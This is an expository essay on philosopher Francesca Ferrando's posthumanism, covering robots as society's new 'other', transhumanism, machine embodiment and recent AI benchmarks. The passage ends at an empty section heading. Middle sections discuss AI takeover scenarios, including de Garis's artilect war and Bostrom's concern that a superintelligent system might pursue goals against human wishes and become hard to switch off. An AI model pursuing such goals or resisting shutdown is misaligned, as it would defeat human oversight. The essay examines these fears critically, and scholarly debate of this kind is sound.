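# Francesca Ferrando on artificial intelligence, robots and non-human agency

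## Who is Francesca Ferrando, and what is philosophical posthumanism?

Francesca Ferrando (they/them) is an Italian-born philosopher who has taught at New York University since 2014. They write on posthumanism, a family of views whose holders reject both a fixed idea of the human and the habit of putting humans at the centre of the world. Ferrando studied literature and philosophy in Turin, then gender studies in Utrecht under the feminist philosopher Rosi Braidotti, and received a doctorate from Roma Tre University in Rome in June 2013.

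Ferrando sets out their position in four main works. Their doctoral thesis, *The Posthuman* (2013), contains most of it, along with a survey on gender and artificial intelligence (AI) that Ferrando ran with Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. The article *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms* (2013) distinguishes the schools of thought that share the word "posthuman", and is available in at least eight other languages. The thesis became an Italian book in 2016 and then, expanded and translated, *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019). *The Art of Being Posthuman* (2023) presents eight meditations on how a person might live by these ideas. The publisher dates its first edition to December 2023, though some listings give 2024 and Ferrando's own page gives "Fall 2023 / Winter 2024".

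### The three parts

In the 2019 book, Ferrando defines philosophical posthumanism as a post-humanism, a post-anthropocentrism and a post-dualism. Braidotti had already combined the first two. Ferrando added the third, as Aleksandar Talovic points out in *Towards the Posthuman Here and Now* (2020), though the adjective "post-dualistic" already appears in the 2013 article.

Post-humanism is the criticism of "the human" as a single general figure. Philosophers and lawmakers have written about this figure as if it stood for everyone, but it usually turns out to be a white, heterosexual man with property. One example of such generalizing is the claim that humanity now lives online. In the thesis, Ferrando quotes the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who pointed out in 1999 that some thirty million Americans were on the Internet, while 70 percent of the world's population had never made a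 phone call. A description of "the human condition" based on the first group left out most humans. Ferrando directs this criticism at their own colleagues, since a posthumanism limited to gadgets would be a pastime for the well-off.

Ferrando uses the prefix "post" without claiming that humanism is over. Antihumanists, above all Michel Foucault, had announced the "death of Man", and Ferrando asks in reply who killed him and who survived to tell of it. People who do philosophy in a human language, for human readers, still carry humanist assumptions. Ferrando therefore sides with Jacques Derrida, who examined such assumptions while still working within them, and calls philosophical posthumanism a "philosophy of mediation".

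Post-anthropocentrism is the view that humans are one species among others, with no claim to be the measure of the rest. Paying attention to animals is not enough to reach this view, a point Ferrando takes from Cary Wolfe, a theorist of animal studies. Wolfe warned that a liberal humanist can extend concern to one neglected group after another without ever questioning the human subject who extends it. Suppose campaigners win legal protection for chimpanzees on the ground that chimpanzees resemble people. The chimpanzees benefit, but they are still judged by a human standard. In the 2013 article, Ferrando adds that no other primacy, such as that of machines, should replace the human one.

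Post-dualism is the refusal to think in strict opposed pairs such as mind and body, human and animal, or organism and machine. Someone with an electronic pacemaker, for example, has a living body that depends on a device to keep its rhythm, so it would be odd to classify them as only an organism or only a machine. Ferrando also objects that the people who drew the distinctions in question placed themselves on the better side, as European writers did when they set "the West" against "the Orient".

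### From excluded humans to non-humans

The argument that connects the three parts begins with the history of how societies have granted and withdrawn the status of "human". Ferrando works through four cases that excluded people from the category in different ways: chattel slavery, genocide, freak shows and witch trials. South Carolina's Negro Act of 1740 turned enslaved people from freehold property into personal chattels and made it lawful to kill one who struck a white person while resisting examination. Audiences at freak shows knew that the people on display had human parents, but still used them to define what counted as normal. In the European witch trials, which led to the execution of perhaps sixty thousand people, most of them women, the accusers attributed superhuman powers to their victims.

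Ferrando concludes that "human" works better as a verb than as a noun. They borrow the idea from feminist theory, where Simone de Beauvoir had written that one is not born a woman but becomes one, and Donna Haraway had called gender a verb. Ferrando uses "humanizing" for what people with the power to define the human do to themselves and to others. They prefer the word to "anthropological machine", the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's name for the process by which Western thinkers have separated man from animal. Ferrando objects that a machine runs by itself, so the metaphor hides who is doing the defining. They also observe that Agamben's book on the subject never mentions the exclusion of women.

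Ferrando argues that recognizing non-human difference starts with recognizing the differences among humans. A thinker who moves "the human" out of the centre without asking which humans the word ever covered leaves the old, narrow idea of the human intact. In the 2013 article, Ferrando therefore criticizes colleagues who embrace the "exotic" difference of the robot or the alien but skip feminism and critical race studies. Ferrando ranks neither human nor non-human difference above the other.

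This is persuasive as advice on where to begin. People who have seen a definition of "human" serve those who wrote it will be more alert when someone proposes another. A further, weaker claim would be that because slaveholders were wrong to exclude enslaved people, anyone who excludes an animal or a machine is also wrong. Enslaved people were always human, whatever the law said, and we can't assume the same of an animal or a machine. Ferrando's wording commits them only to the advice, but the historical cases make the further claim seem better supported than it is.

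One of those cases is also a problem for post-dualism. Ferrando quotes the historian Kathleen Kete on Nazi ideology, which replaced the line between humans and animals with a racial hierarchy that placed wolves and eagles above Jews and Poles. Blurring that dualism helped the killers. The harm came from the ranking, so the ethics of Ferrando's scheme has to depend mostly on rejecting hierarchy and rather little on softening boundaries.

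### The quarrel with transhumanism

Readers often confuse posthumanism with transhumanism, the movement for enhancing humans through technology, and much of Ferrando's early work is an attempt to separate them. Both took shape around 1990 and treat the human as changeable. Posthumanism grew out of postmodernism and its criticism of reason and progress, whereas transhumanists trace their ideas to the Enlightenment and keep its confidence in both. Many transhumanists therefore use "posthuman" to mean a future being, produced by life extension, mind uploading or genetic redesign, while Ferrando uses it to mean a way of thinking that is available now.

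Ferrando calls transhumanism an "ultra-humanism", a label they take from the scholar Bradley Onishi, because they think transhumanists extend the humanist project without re-examining its picture of the human. Ferrando's best example is Primo Posthuman, a design for a future body by Natasha Vita-More, a leading transhumanist. A table contrasts the old body with the new one, listing "legacy genes" against replaceable genes, a limited lifespan against agelessness, and restricted gender against changeable gender, but it leaves out race. Ferrando asks whose body this is, and what becomes of the history that real bodies carry. They find the same assumption in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that bodies would become "morphable projections of our intelligence", which treats people as minds and the body as their equipment.

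The second charge is techno-reductionism, treating technology as the only way to a better human future. Ferrando argues that because much of the world's population is still occupied with survival, a vision of the future that consists of technical upgrades represents only a small class.

Both charges fit some transhumanists better than others. Ferrando reports that democratic transhumanists, such as James Hughes, call for equal access to enhancement, which answers at least part of the complaint about class. In a footnote to the thesis, written after a clarification from Vita-More, Ferrando concedes that transhumanists do value the human body. Natalia Mikoś, in *The Evolution Within Human* (2021), adds a group that Ferrando leaves out, the anarchist-transhumanists, who want both enhancement and an end to hierarchy. Ferrando is also less hostile to transhumanism than the label suggests, writing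 in 2019 that its reflection on technology deserves to be cherished.

### Technology as a way of revealing

Ferrando's alternative to techno-reductionism comes largely from Martin Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1953). Heidegger starts from the ordinary view that technology is a means to an end. On that view, the only question is how to master it, and this becomes more urgent as technology seems to slip out of control. He then asks what follows if technology is more than a means. The Greek word *technē* was linked to *poiēsis*, bringing something forth, and to *epistēmē*, knowledge. Making a thing meant letting something appear that could not be seen before. Technology in this sense is a way of revealing the world.

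Heidegger continues that modern technology also reveals things, but narrowly. It shows the earth as a coal-mining district, the soil as a mineral deposit, and everything as stock available on demand. He calls this *Gestell*, usually translated "Enframing". He finds nothing demonic in the machines, but he sees a danger that people who order the whole world as stock will end up as stock themselves, while imagining that they are its lords.

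In the thesis, Ferrando uses the essay to extend Heidegger's criticism to transhumanism, because transhumanism emphasizes reason, progress and mastery. Ferrando also uses it to develop a middle position, in which technology is neither an enemy to rebel against nor a god that will save humanity, but "a trait of the human outfit". The phrase reflects technogenesis, the idea that humans and their tools have shaped each other throughout the history of the species. Transhumanists also accept technogenesis, so the dispute is over its implications.

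Ferrando turns to what Foucault called technologies of the self for a kind of technology that escapes Enframing. These are the practices by which people work on their own bodies, thoughts and conduct to change themselves. The thesis applies the idea to people whom others had dehumanized, and counts the spirituals and daily resistance of enslaved people in America among these practices. The example connects the account of technology to the argument about exclusion. It also makes "technology" a very broad term that covers both spirituals and power stations. That breadth is useful in answering someone who thinks only of devices, but it gives little help in judging a particular device.

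### What reviewers made of the 2019 book

Reviewers liked the book as a guide. Russell Kilbourn thought it an exemplary introduction to the field for its lucid survey, and especially valued its distinction between transhumanism and posthumanism. Not every reader picked up this distinction. Roberto Manzocco, in *Philosophical Posthumanism by Francesca Ferrando* (2020), reports Ferrando as arguing that transhumanism is a manifestation of posthumanist philosophy, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 article's description of the two movements as "independent, yet related". Talovic enjoyed the format, a long chain of short questions with answers, and compared it to a web search.

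In *Francesca Ferrando, 'Philosophical Posthumanism'*, Alexander Thomas admires Ferrando's book but thinks its central terms are too loose. He argues that post-anthropocentrism could be an ethical ideal, that people should weigh the interests of other species, or the much bolder claim that people can come to know the world from a standpoint other than their own. He finds both in the book and thinks Ferrando doesn't choose between them. Kilbourn sees an irony in post-anthropocentrism, since only humans are in a position to give up human privilege, and Manzocco calls the view from outside the human "largely unknowable".

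Ferrando anticipated this problem. In the thesis, they concede that posthumanism is a theory by humans and for humans, and quote Hannah Arendt's remark that defining our own nature would be like jumping over our own shadows. They respond by admitting their human standpoint and declining to rank it above others. That is enough for the ethical ideal, but it does not support the bolder claim, because a person can be modest about the human point of view and still have no access to a bat's.

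Thomas grants the post-dualist point that strict dualisms can do harm, but he argues that ethics still needs distinctions. If the differences between living and lifeless, or sentient and non-sentient, lose their importance, it becomes unclear on what grounds anyone could object to a harmful technology. He prefers complexity theory, which lets an analyst draw provisional boundaries around overlapping systems. He is most critical of Ferrando's suggestion, in a passage about AI takeover, that less dualistic human societies would keep advanced AI from discriminating against humans. He writes that this idea "borders on the simplistic". He also finds the book's mediating tone too passive for a work that deals with genocide and ecological collapse.

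Other complaints are about coverage. Mikoś regrets the absence of xenofeminism, whose proponents want to use reason and technology to abolish gender, and calls the inquiry "not entirely bias-free". Kilbourn wanted more about God.

### Where AI comes in

In the introduction to the thesis, Ferrando calls for a theory of knowledge that draws on non-human experience, including that of non-human animals, artificial intelligence, robotics and "even unknown forms of life", without ranking AI above the animals. AI is again one topic among several ten years later in *The Art of Being Posthuman*, where the table of contents places "AI Takeover" and "Enlightened Robots" in one of eight meditations, alongside others on human evolution, ecology and the cosmos. Including AI as a source of knowledge in this way assumes that an AI system has something like experience for others to learn from, and the thesis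 introduction offers no argument for that. Ferrando is more guarded about the process of humanizing. They write that only humans have ever had a say in what "human" means, and that animals and machines have not "yet" had access to that decision.

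## Why does Ferrando warn against making robots the new "other"?

Ferrando gave this warning in the thesis chapter on the gender and AI survey at Reading. They argue that robots are taking over the role of symbolic other, which Western societies used to assign to excluded groups of people. A symbolic other is a group or thing that people cast as the opposite of "the human", so that those who count as human can define themselves against it.

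### From excluded people to the automaton

Ferrando begins with the white man whom Western thinkers had treated as the model of "the human". He described himself through pairs: male and female, white and black, citizen and alien, human and machine. Ferrando likens this to the psychoanalytic story of the child and the mother, in which a self forms by separating from another. Laws, unpunished violence, scientific claims and superstitions kept his side of each pair dominant. Ferrando also lists "sincere love", presumably because affection can keep someone in a lower position too.

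More recently, women, people of African descent, gay and lesbian people, disabled people and others have begun to speak for themselves, which makes them harder to use as a blank opposite. Western governments have also outlawed open discrimination. Ferrando concludes that the role of symbolic other became vacant and that the automaton has filled it. The robot now attracts both fear and fascination. It is "the slave who should never rebel", and also a god whose superiority puts it beyond human understanding.

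The chronology is the weakest part of Ferrando's argument. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and the golem of Jewish folklore is older still, so Western audiences feared artificial beings long before the groups on Ferrando's list won equal rights. Nor have those groups stopped being treated as "other". Ferrando acknowledges in "Who is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?", which Grunert, Craglia and colleagues published in *HumaniTies and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that systemic racism and sexism still shut many people out of political power. The argument is more convincing as a claim about a shared pattern. People describe robots in ways that they have also described slaves, women and foreigners, and they can do both at once. This claim doesn't depend on robots having become frightening because other groups were no longer available as the "other".

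Ferrando takes the remedy from feminist and postcolonial thinkers, who began from their own experience and did not need an opposite to know who they were. Ferrando hopes that people can approach robots in the same way, rather than with the mixture of love and hate that Ferrando blames for "much cultural and physical abuse".

### Two meanings of "other"

Ferrando wants people to take the difference between robots and humans more seriously. Ferrando rejects the mirror image, a picture of the robot that people make by listing whatever they don't want to be. Someone who calls machines cold in order to feel warm by comparison has learned nothing about machines. The real difference lies in what robots are and may become, and Ferrando expects them to evolve in "unique and peculiar ways" that are hard to predict. As a rough test, a description of robots is a mirror image if it would change when the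 speaker's self-image changed but not when the robots changed.

Ferrando also writes that robots are "the other, the same and the chimera" at the same time. They are other because they can communicate in a human code without being human. They are the same because people have built them out of human knowledge and human categories. And they can be chimeras, mixtures of unlike parts, because a mechanical body can house a biological brain. Warwick and his colleagues at Reading had worked on such a robot, controlled by cultured rat neurons. If robots are all three, it is hard to draw a single line between them and humans. Ferrando adds that robots "transcend" the human material they come from, but gives no argument for that.

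The description dates from 2013 and concerns robots. Applying it to current language models is an inference, but it fits them rather well, apart from the biological brain. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, so much of what they produce is familiar. But a model has no childhood, and many copies of it can hold separate conversations at once.

### The slave who revolts

For the "slave" half of the picture, Ferrando points to the word "robot" itself. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced it in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). He took it from *robota* (forced labour), which Ferrando traces to *rab* (slave). In the play, a company manufactures artificial workers, who rise up and kill almost all of humanity. Ferrando thinks the word already implies the uprising. A slave is wholly under someone else's control, so anyone who imagines a machine as a slave will also imagine it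 wanting its freedom back.

The etymology of "robot" is poor evidence of what people think now, since few English speakers hear "slave" in the word. The plot of the robots' revolt is better evidence, because writers who know no Czech have repeated it for a century. But it does not always make the machine an enemy, and some writers use it to criticize the masters. Čapek ends the play with two robots who have fallen in love and will inherit the earth, and an audience may well side with them against the factory's managers.

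In a footnote, Ferrando quotes the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote in 1958 that ideas about slavery and freedom get in the way of understanding how people and machines relate. He thought we have to know the technical object in itself. His point can be taken further than Ferrando takes it. If a machine has no will, "slave" and "rebel" are both the wrong words for it. But an engineer can still worry that people will be unable to stop an AI system that pursues a badly specified goal, without supposing that the system resents anyone. Ferrando's account of the slave story explains a good deal about films and novels but much less about this worry.

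### The comparison with Japan

If fear of robots comes from a Western habit of thought, people elsewhere should feel it less. Ferrando offers Japan as an example. They cite Naho Kitano, who in 2007 linked Japanese openness to robots with Shinto animism, the belief that spirits live in natural things and, by later extension, in everyday tools and utensils. They also cite Masahiro Mori, a pioneer of Japanese robotics, who in 1974 presented robots as beings that could attain buddhahood. In 2010 a robot conducted a wedding in Tokyo. Ferrando concludes that the West portrays the robot as an "other" that might rebel, while in Japan robots "partake of the spiritual quest".

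Attitude surveys give this contrast little support. For *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was not representative of any country. For *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman, Sandosh Vasudevan and Chin-Chang Ho compared staff at an American university and a Japanese one, using direct questions and tests of automatic association. Both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

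Selma Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's "Robotics Culture"*, gives another reason to be cautious about the religious explanation. She describes how Japanese roboticists helped link robots to national tradition as they designed and promoted their machines. An account of Japanese robots that relies on what roboticists say about Japan may therefore repeat their own presentation of their work. Ferrando also complains that Japanese anime and manga, like mainstream science fiction elsewhere, leave patriarchal roles untouched, so a robot can have a place in spiritual life and still play a subordinate part in a story.

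So the contrast holds between certain stories and religious ideas, but not between two populations. That is probably enough for Ferrando's argument, because Mori's Buddhist view of robots shows that people can imagine robots without imagining masters and slaves, even if most people in Japan have never thought of robots his way.

### The reply to Hugo de Garis

Ferrando's most direct answer to fear of AI is a reply to Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who wrote *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect with godlike powers. De Garis thought the most urgent political question of this century would be which species is to dominate, and he summed up the choice in a slogan: "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?" Ferrando replies that the core question is why some humans constantly need to think in terms of war, confrontation and a lack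 of dialogue. Ferrando explains this need through the history of dualism.

This does not answer de Garis, because the origin of a fear doesn't show that it is unfounded. Villagers may fear their river because of a legend about an angry spirit, and the river may still flood. De Garis could accept everything Ferrando says about Western men and their opposites and still ask what a machine far more capable than any human would do.

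Ferrando gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and is better understood as criticizing how de Garis frames the problem. The slogan offers two outcomes, and humans end up beneath the machines in both. It leaves out a future in which neither side dominates, and one in which people decide not to build such machines. The framing matters because people who see a contest between species will look for ways to win it. The war in de Garis's book, however, is between humans who want to build artilects and humans who want to prevent it, so Ferrando's question about why people think in terms of war suits the book better than the slogan suggests.

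### Fear as a self-fulfilling prophecy

In the 2022 essay, Ferrando argues that people who keep presenting AI as the enemy are helping to create an enemy, though that enemy "may not be AI, but the human intentions" of those who develop AI. The abstract of *Кто боится искусственного интеллекта?* (2025), a Russian translation published with Ferrando's consent, drops the "may" and places the real danger in those intentions.

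Ferrando's example is Elon Musk, who called for a regulator to oversee the development of superintelligence. Ferrando agrees that such a body is "certainly needed", but Musk thought regulation would not be enough. He warned that AI might come to treat humans like house pets unless people could connect their brains to computers, and in 2016 he co-founded Neuralink to develop such a connection. Ferrando sums up the reasoning as "become technology, or die out". Ferrando doesn't object to brain implants as such, and mentions that deep brain stimulation already helps people with Parkinson's disease. Their objection is that frightened people will accept risks they would otherwise question, such as giving a private company access to their neural data. They recall the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, which had used Facebook data for psychological targeting.

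The example shows how fear of one technology can make another more attractive, but not that fear makes an AI takeover more likely. Warnings can also have the opposite effect, when people take them seriously enough to prevent what they predict. For the claim about prophecy, Ferrando cites an encyclopedia entry by Michael Biggs whose title covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies. The regulator that Ferrando supports would be one way to prevent a predicted harm, and Musk's own call for a regulator came from fear. Bad intentions are also not the only source of danger, because well-meaning developers can build a system that behaves in ways they never wanted.

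Another contributor to the volume, Lorenzo Gerbi, makes a similar argument using *Frankenstein*. In his reading, the creature becomes a monster because the people around it lack empathy and expect a monster, and he suggests that public dread could do the same to AI. He does not explain how, but either an AI would have to respond to how people treat it, or its developers would have to build their own dread into it.

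### Who would lose the crown?

Ferrando also questions the word "we" in stories of AI takeover. They paraphrase these stories as saying that "we" humans may lose our crown, meaning dominion over the planet. Ferrando points out that many humans never had this dominion to lose, because racism and sexism kept them out of power.

This is a good objection to complaints about lost status, but it has less force against fears of extinction. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked in an open letter whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Ferrando's question about who counts as "us" applies to the letter's wording, but people with no power can still be replaced or killed, and may have fewer ways to protect themselves than rich people.

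In *The Posthuman Divine* (2020), an introduction to a special issue on the future of religion, Ferrando notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that AI could take over, and replies that it "has already taken over". Ferrando's reason is that most people in post-industrial societies spend more time in front of a screen than in human company. Ferrando repeats the claim in the 2022 essay and calls it a wake-up call, mentioning the food supply's reliance on AI and the May 2021 cyberattack that stopped a major American fuel pipeline.

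Ferrando changes the meaning of "take over" here. Bostrom worries that a superintelligent system might pursue its own goals against human wishes, which is different from a society of people staring at phones. The pipeline attack shows that people depend on computers, but humans carried it out with ordinary ransomware. Dependence does bear on Bostrom's concern, because a society that can't function without its machines would find it harder to switch them off. Ferrando doesn't make that connection, which would make the fear look more reasonable.

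### The robot as god

*The Posthuman Divine* is also where Ferrando says most about the reverse case, in which technology takes over some of God's functions. Ferrando notes that people who used to say "only God knows" now say "let me Google it", and that many users treat the internet as a final source of truth. The 2022 essay adds that God used to watch everyone, and now other people do so through their devices.

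Ferrando describes this as a substitute faith but then comes close to joining it. They suggest that robots and avatars may become prophets, and that if God is everywhere, God is on the internet too. They write that some could point out that Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017, "on some level is already enlightened", because most of its public answers treat humanity, technology and ecology as parts of one spiritual quest. Sophia's makers wrote many of its answers in advance, so any wisdom in them may well be the makers' own. An audience that credits the robot with that wisdom is doing what Ferrando warned about in the thesis. Ferrando would probably answer that a robot prophet would not be a superior being, because in their view the divine ranks nothing above anything else. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help a listener tell whether a robot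 is enlightened or reciting a well-written script.

### *The Art of Being Posthuman* and later statements

Ferrando returned to these themes in "Technological Enhancement", Meditation 6 of the 2023 book *The Art of Being Posthuman*. In a July 2024 review, Miriana Maio reports that Ferrando acknowledges the benefits of technology there but also raises AI takeover as a potential risk, and that the meditation leads to the question of whether technological entities have any form of awareness. If Maio is right, Ferrando is more open to the danger in the book than in the remark that AI has already taken over.

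The meditation's topics follow the earlier essays closely. "Enlightened Robots" recalls the subtitle of *The Posthuman Divine*, "When Robots Can Be Enlightened". "Algorithmic Predestination" comes shortly after "Big Data", "Microtargeting" and "Data Awareness", which suggests a concern with companies that predict and steer what people do. That would fit Ferrando's 2022 essay, which describes data brokers who sell people's information without their agreement. In that essay Ferrando also argues that technology is already aware, because awareness is "the mark of existence". This definition makes everything that exists aware, so it doesn't distinguish robots from other objects.

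There is little record of what Ferrando has said about AI since the 2019 book. Besides the Russian translation, a Polish journal published part of that book as *Techniki posthumanistyczne jako sposoby odkrywania* (2025), which treats technology as neither enemy nor god and so rules out both halves of the mirror image. Ferrando's newer work has tended towards posthumanism as a way of living. New Books Network broadcast a collective reading of their *Existential Posthumanism: A Manifesto*, set to music, and Soeiro (2026) interviewed them in *Rivers of thought*, under the subtitle "An existential journey through posthumanism". Ferrando's list of events, *Projects & Community Building*, runs to 2024, but its only AI conference dates from 2015, when they sat on the programme committee for a convention of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour. The list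 also records that since 2019 they have advised the Lifeboat Foundation, whose stated goal is "Safeguarding Humanity". This role is weak evidence of Ferrando's views, but it counts against the idea that they think technological dangers are imaginary.

### What kind of other can an AI be?

Ferrando's main statements on the robot as other predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many people now talk to machines every day, and some users of the companion chatbot Replika regard it as a partner or friend. Ferrando warns against exaggerating the difference between human and machine, but these users may be underestimating it.

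Scholars of communication have usually treated technology as an instrument through which one person reaches another. *Duty Now and for the Future* (2023) is an essay on whether the "other" in a conversation could be something besides a human subject. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of otherness*, Fernandez-Borsot (2025) asks what kind of other AIs would be in a future where social robots, artificial companions and romantic chatbots are common. Fernandez-Borsot describes such AIs as serviceable, commodified, surveillant, authoritative, "techno-standardized" and "interiority-less", meaning they have no inner life.

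Some of these features match Ferrando's picture. A serviceable commodity resembles the slave, and an authority that watches its users resembles the god. But Ferrando thinks people project the images of slave and god onto robots, while Fernandez-Borsot treats the features as belonging to the AIs. A companion chatbot is a product, and the company behind it can store what its users confide. Users can't remove these features by thinking less dualistically, because the company would have to build or sell something else.

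Fernandez-Borsot considers three futures, called confusion, degradation and transformation, and finds only transformation ethically acceptable. It would require society to create a new category, the "analytical other", with its own ontological status and a set of roles that an AI may take. Ferrando wants people to loosen their existing categories, while Fernandez-Borsot wants them to add one and set rules for it. The rules would help someone decide whether a chatbot may act as a therapist or a spouse. Ferrando's warning still applies to how people define the category, because calling AI "interiority-less" defines it by what it lacks compared with humans. That description may be accurate for present systems. To keep the category from becoming another mirror image of humans, people would have to be willing to revise it if they found good evidence of an inner life in a machine.

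## Should AI be modelled on the human, and can a machine be an agent?

AI researchers, too, have long described machines by what they lack compared with humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers were worst at what comes most naturally to people, such as seeing, hearing, handling objects, learning languages and common sense, but did well at things people find hard. He called this a "dichotomy" and a giant clue to how to build an intelligent machine. In the thesis, Ferrando objects that Moravec treats human intelligence as the finished form, so that any difference looks like a defect. Ferrando would call the relationship a complementarity, in which each side does well what the other does badly.

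Ferrando also accuses Moravec and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, of treating the body as dispensable. On Ferrando's reading, Minsky ignored the body's part in forming the mind, and Moravec looked forward to a "postbiological" future. Ferrando finds the same attitude in people who expect to copy minds from brains into computers without losing anything important. Ferrando sees this attitude as the old dualism of mind and body, in which Western thinkers put women, black people and nature on the side of the body.

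The charge fits Moravec's forecasts better than his engineering. He spent years building robots that could see and move, and he argued that machine intelligence would develop from those skills, as animal intelligence had. He thought a mind needed a body to develop but could later do without that particular body, because he regarded a person as a pattern that could continue in other material. Ferrando can reasonably object to this view of the person, but Moravec did not overlook the body.

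### Kevin Warwick's alternative

Ferrando sides with Kevin Warwick, who used his own body for research. In 2002 surgeons implanted an array of a hundred electrodes into a nerve in his left arm, and he used it to control a robotic arm in Reading while he was in New York. When they removed the implant, they found no infection, and blood vessels had grown around it. Ferrando concludes that his body had recognized the chip as its own. This reading is generous, because tissue also grows around an implant when the body walls off a foreign object.

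In a 2012 introduction to AI, Warwick wrote that computers may understand things differently from humans, as animals probably do, and that this doesn't make one intelligent and the other not. Ferrando agrees, and calls AI "another type of intelligence" that people should not reduce to the human range. But in a 2009 lecture in Vienna, which Ferrando attended, Warwick said that human beings "are destined to be a subspecies", because machines would become more intelligent than people who did not merge with technology. This claim ranks both kinds of intelligence on one scale, which is inconsistent with what he wrote in 2012. Ferrando took the remark as a challenge to fixed ideas of the human rather than a forecast, but Warwick had already argued for machine superiority in his book *March of the Machines* (1997).

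### How different are current systems?

Recent tests support the claim that AI is different, because models sometimes fail tasks that few people would expect a similarly skilled human to find hard. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when the researchers required a correct answer every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a task. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with AI's successes on much harder tasks, such as a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest.

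Models from different companies also seem to share this pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a study of visual puzzles, classified 8,573 failed attempts and attributed 53 percent to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause.

However, Kelly and colleagues chose their tasks to bring out this kind of failure. At least one of five models had to fail to answer each original question correctly, and the failure had to look absurd to a person. The exam therefore shows that unhuman errors exist, but not how common they are in everyday use. "Easy" also means easy for humans, a standard that Ferrando distrusts. But the researchers needed that standard to find the difference at all, and anyone who gives a job to an AI system needs to know where human intuitions about difficulty will be wrong.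 Comparing AI with humans in this way doesn't rank one above the other in worth.

Complementarity is harder to establish than difference, because it requires each side to be better at something. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on how a scene would change after a movement. People correctly answered 87.2 percent of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3 percent of questions about whether something counted as near. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2 and 85.6 percent. The model was ahead on both kinds of question, although the paper refers to "different strengths". The comparison is only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets. People are still more reliable on simple visual tasks, but that advantage may not last. Moravec's list of things computers do badly included learning languages, which nobody would put on the list now.

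There is also good reason to expect AI to resemble us, because developers train language models on human writing. In an early test, *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), people often gave the same wrong answers as the models, or very similar ones. One question defined X as a man and Y as a woman, so that "XYxx" stood for a family with two boys. Both people and models took the letters as a reference to a transgender person, presumably because X and Y are also the names of chromosomes. The models in that test are long out of date, but the mistake shows how a machine can pick up human associations even if no engineer set out to copy the human mind. Ferrando's phrase "another type of intelligence" is a better description of how current models fail than of what they know.

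Language models are a bigger problem for embodiment, the claim that intelligence depends on having a body that interacts with an environment. Ferrando quotes Warwick and his colleague Slawomir Nasuto, who wrote in 2006 that a satisfactory theory of intelligence must include a physically embodied agent. Language models have learned a great deal from text and images without moving through a world. The models in the *FlowBench* study judged distances better than people did, without explicit three-dimensional input, which weakens any defence of embodiment based on models' visual errors. A defender could plausibly say that models depend on the bodily experience of the people who wrote their training data, but this gives up the claim that every intelligent system needs a body of its own.

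### Life as information, and life in a body

Ferrando makes a similar argument about artificial life, meaning human-made systems that behave like living things. The computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the term in a 1986 paper on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each change state by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. Simple rules can produce patterns that move or copy themselves. Langton wanted to extract the "logical form" of living systems to study life in general, whatever it is made of. Ferrando follows the feminist scholar Sarah Kember, who traced this idea to molecular biologists' picture of the gene as a code. If life is a code, its material hardly matters, a conclusion Ferrando rejects as reductionist.

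Ferrando (2025), in *Sztuczne życie*, a Polish translation of the chapter on artificial life from the 2019 book, holds that life must have a body but allows that the body may be virtual. This greatly weakens the objection, because Langton's patterns have virtual bodies and it is hard to say what he left out. Later in the chapter Ferrando traces electronic devices from the coltan mines of the Democratic Republic of the Congo to toxic waste, which suggests a better version of the argument. A simulated organism still runs on a chip made from mined minerals, so information never exists without matter. Langton could accept that and still maintain that the choice of material doesn't decide whether something is alive.

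Some scientists have used the term "autopoiesis" instead of "life". The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced it in the early 1970s for a system that continually produces and maintains itself. For example, the chemical reactions in a living cell produce the membrane that keeps those reactions together. Maturana and Varela called such systems "machines" to avoid assuming that life must be organic. By their definition, current language models are not alive, because they don't manufacture their own chips or repair themselves.

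Ferrando declines to define life this way, arguing that the definition overemphasizes the organism's autonomy and neglects its exchanges with its surroundings, such as taking in food and releasing waste. This is a little unfair to Maturana and Varela, who recognized these exchanges. They meant that a cell's own organization determines how it responds to what comes in, which is compatible with constant exchange.

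Ferrando values autopoiesis more as an idea about knowledge. In a well-known 1959 experiment, Maturana and other researchers recorded signals from the optic nerves of frogs and found that a frog responds to small moving objects and would starve among motionless food. Its eye passes on an already interpreted version of the scene, shaped by what matters to a frog. Ferrando concludes that human perception is just as particular to its species, and that even the concept of life reflects the way humans perceive. Ferrando also criticizes the experimenters for using animals at all, and for calling every frog "he". The point about perception applies to the exam with the coffee mugs as well, since an image model and a person looking at the same picture may be picking out different things.

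### Computers with neurons

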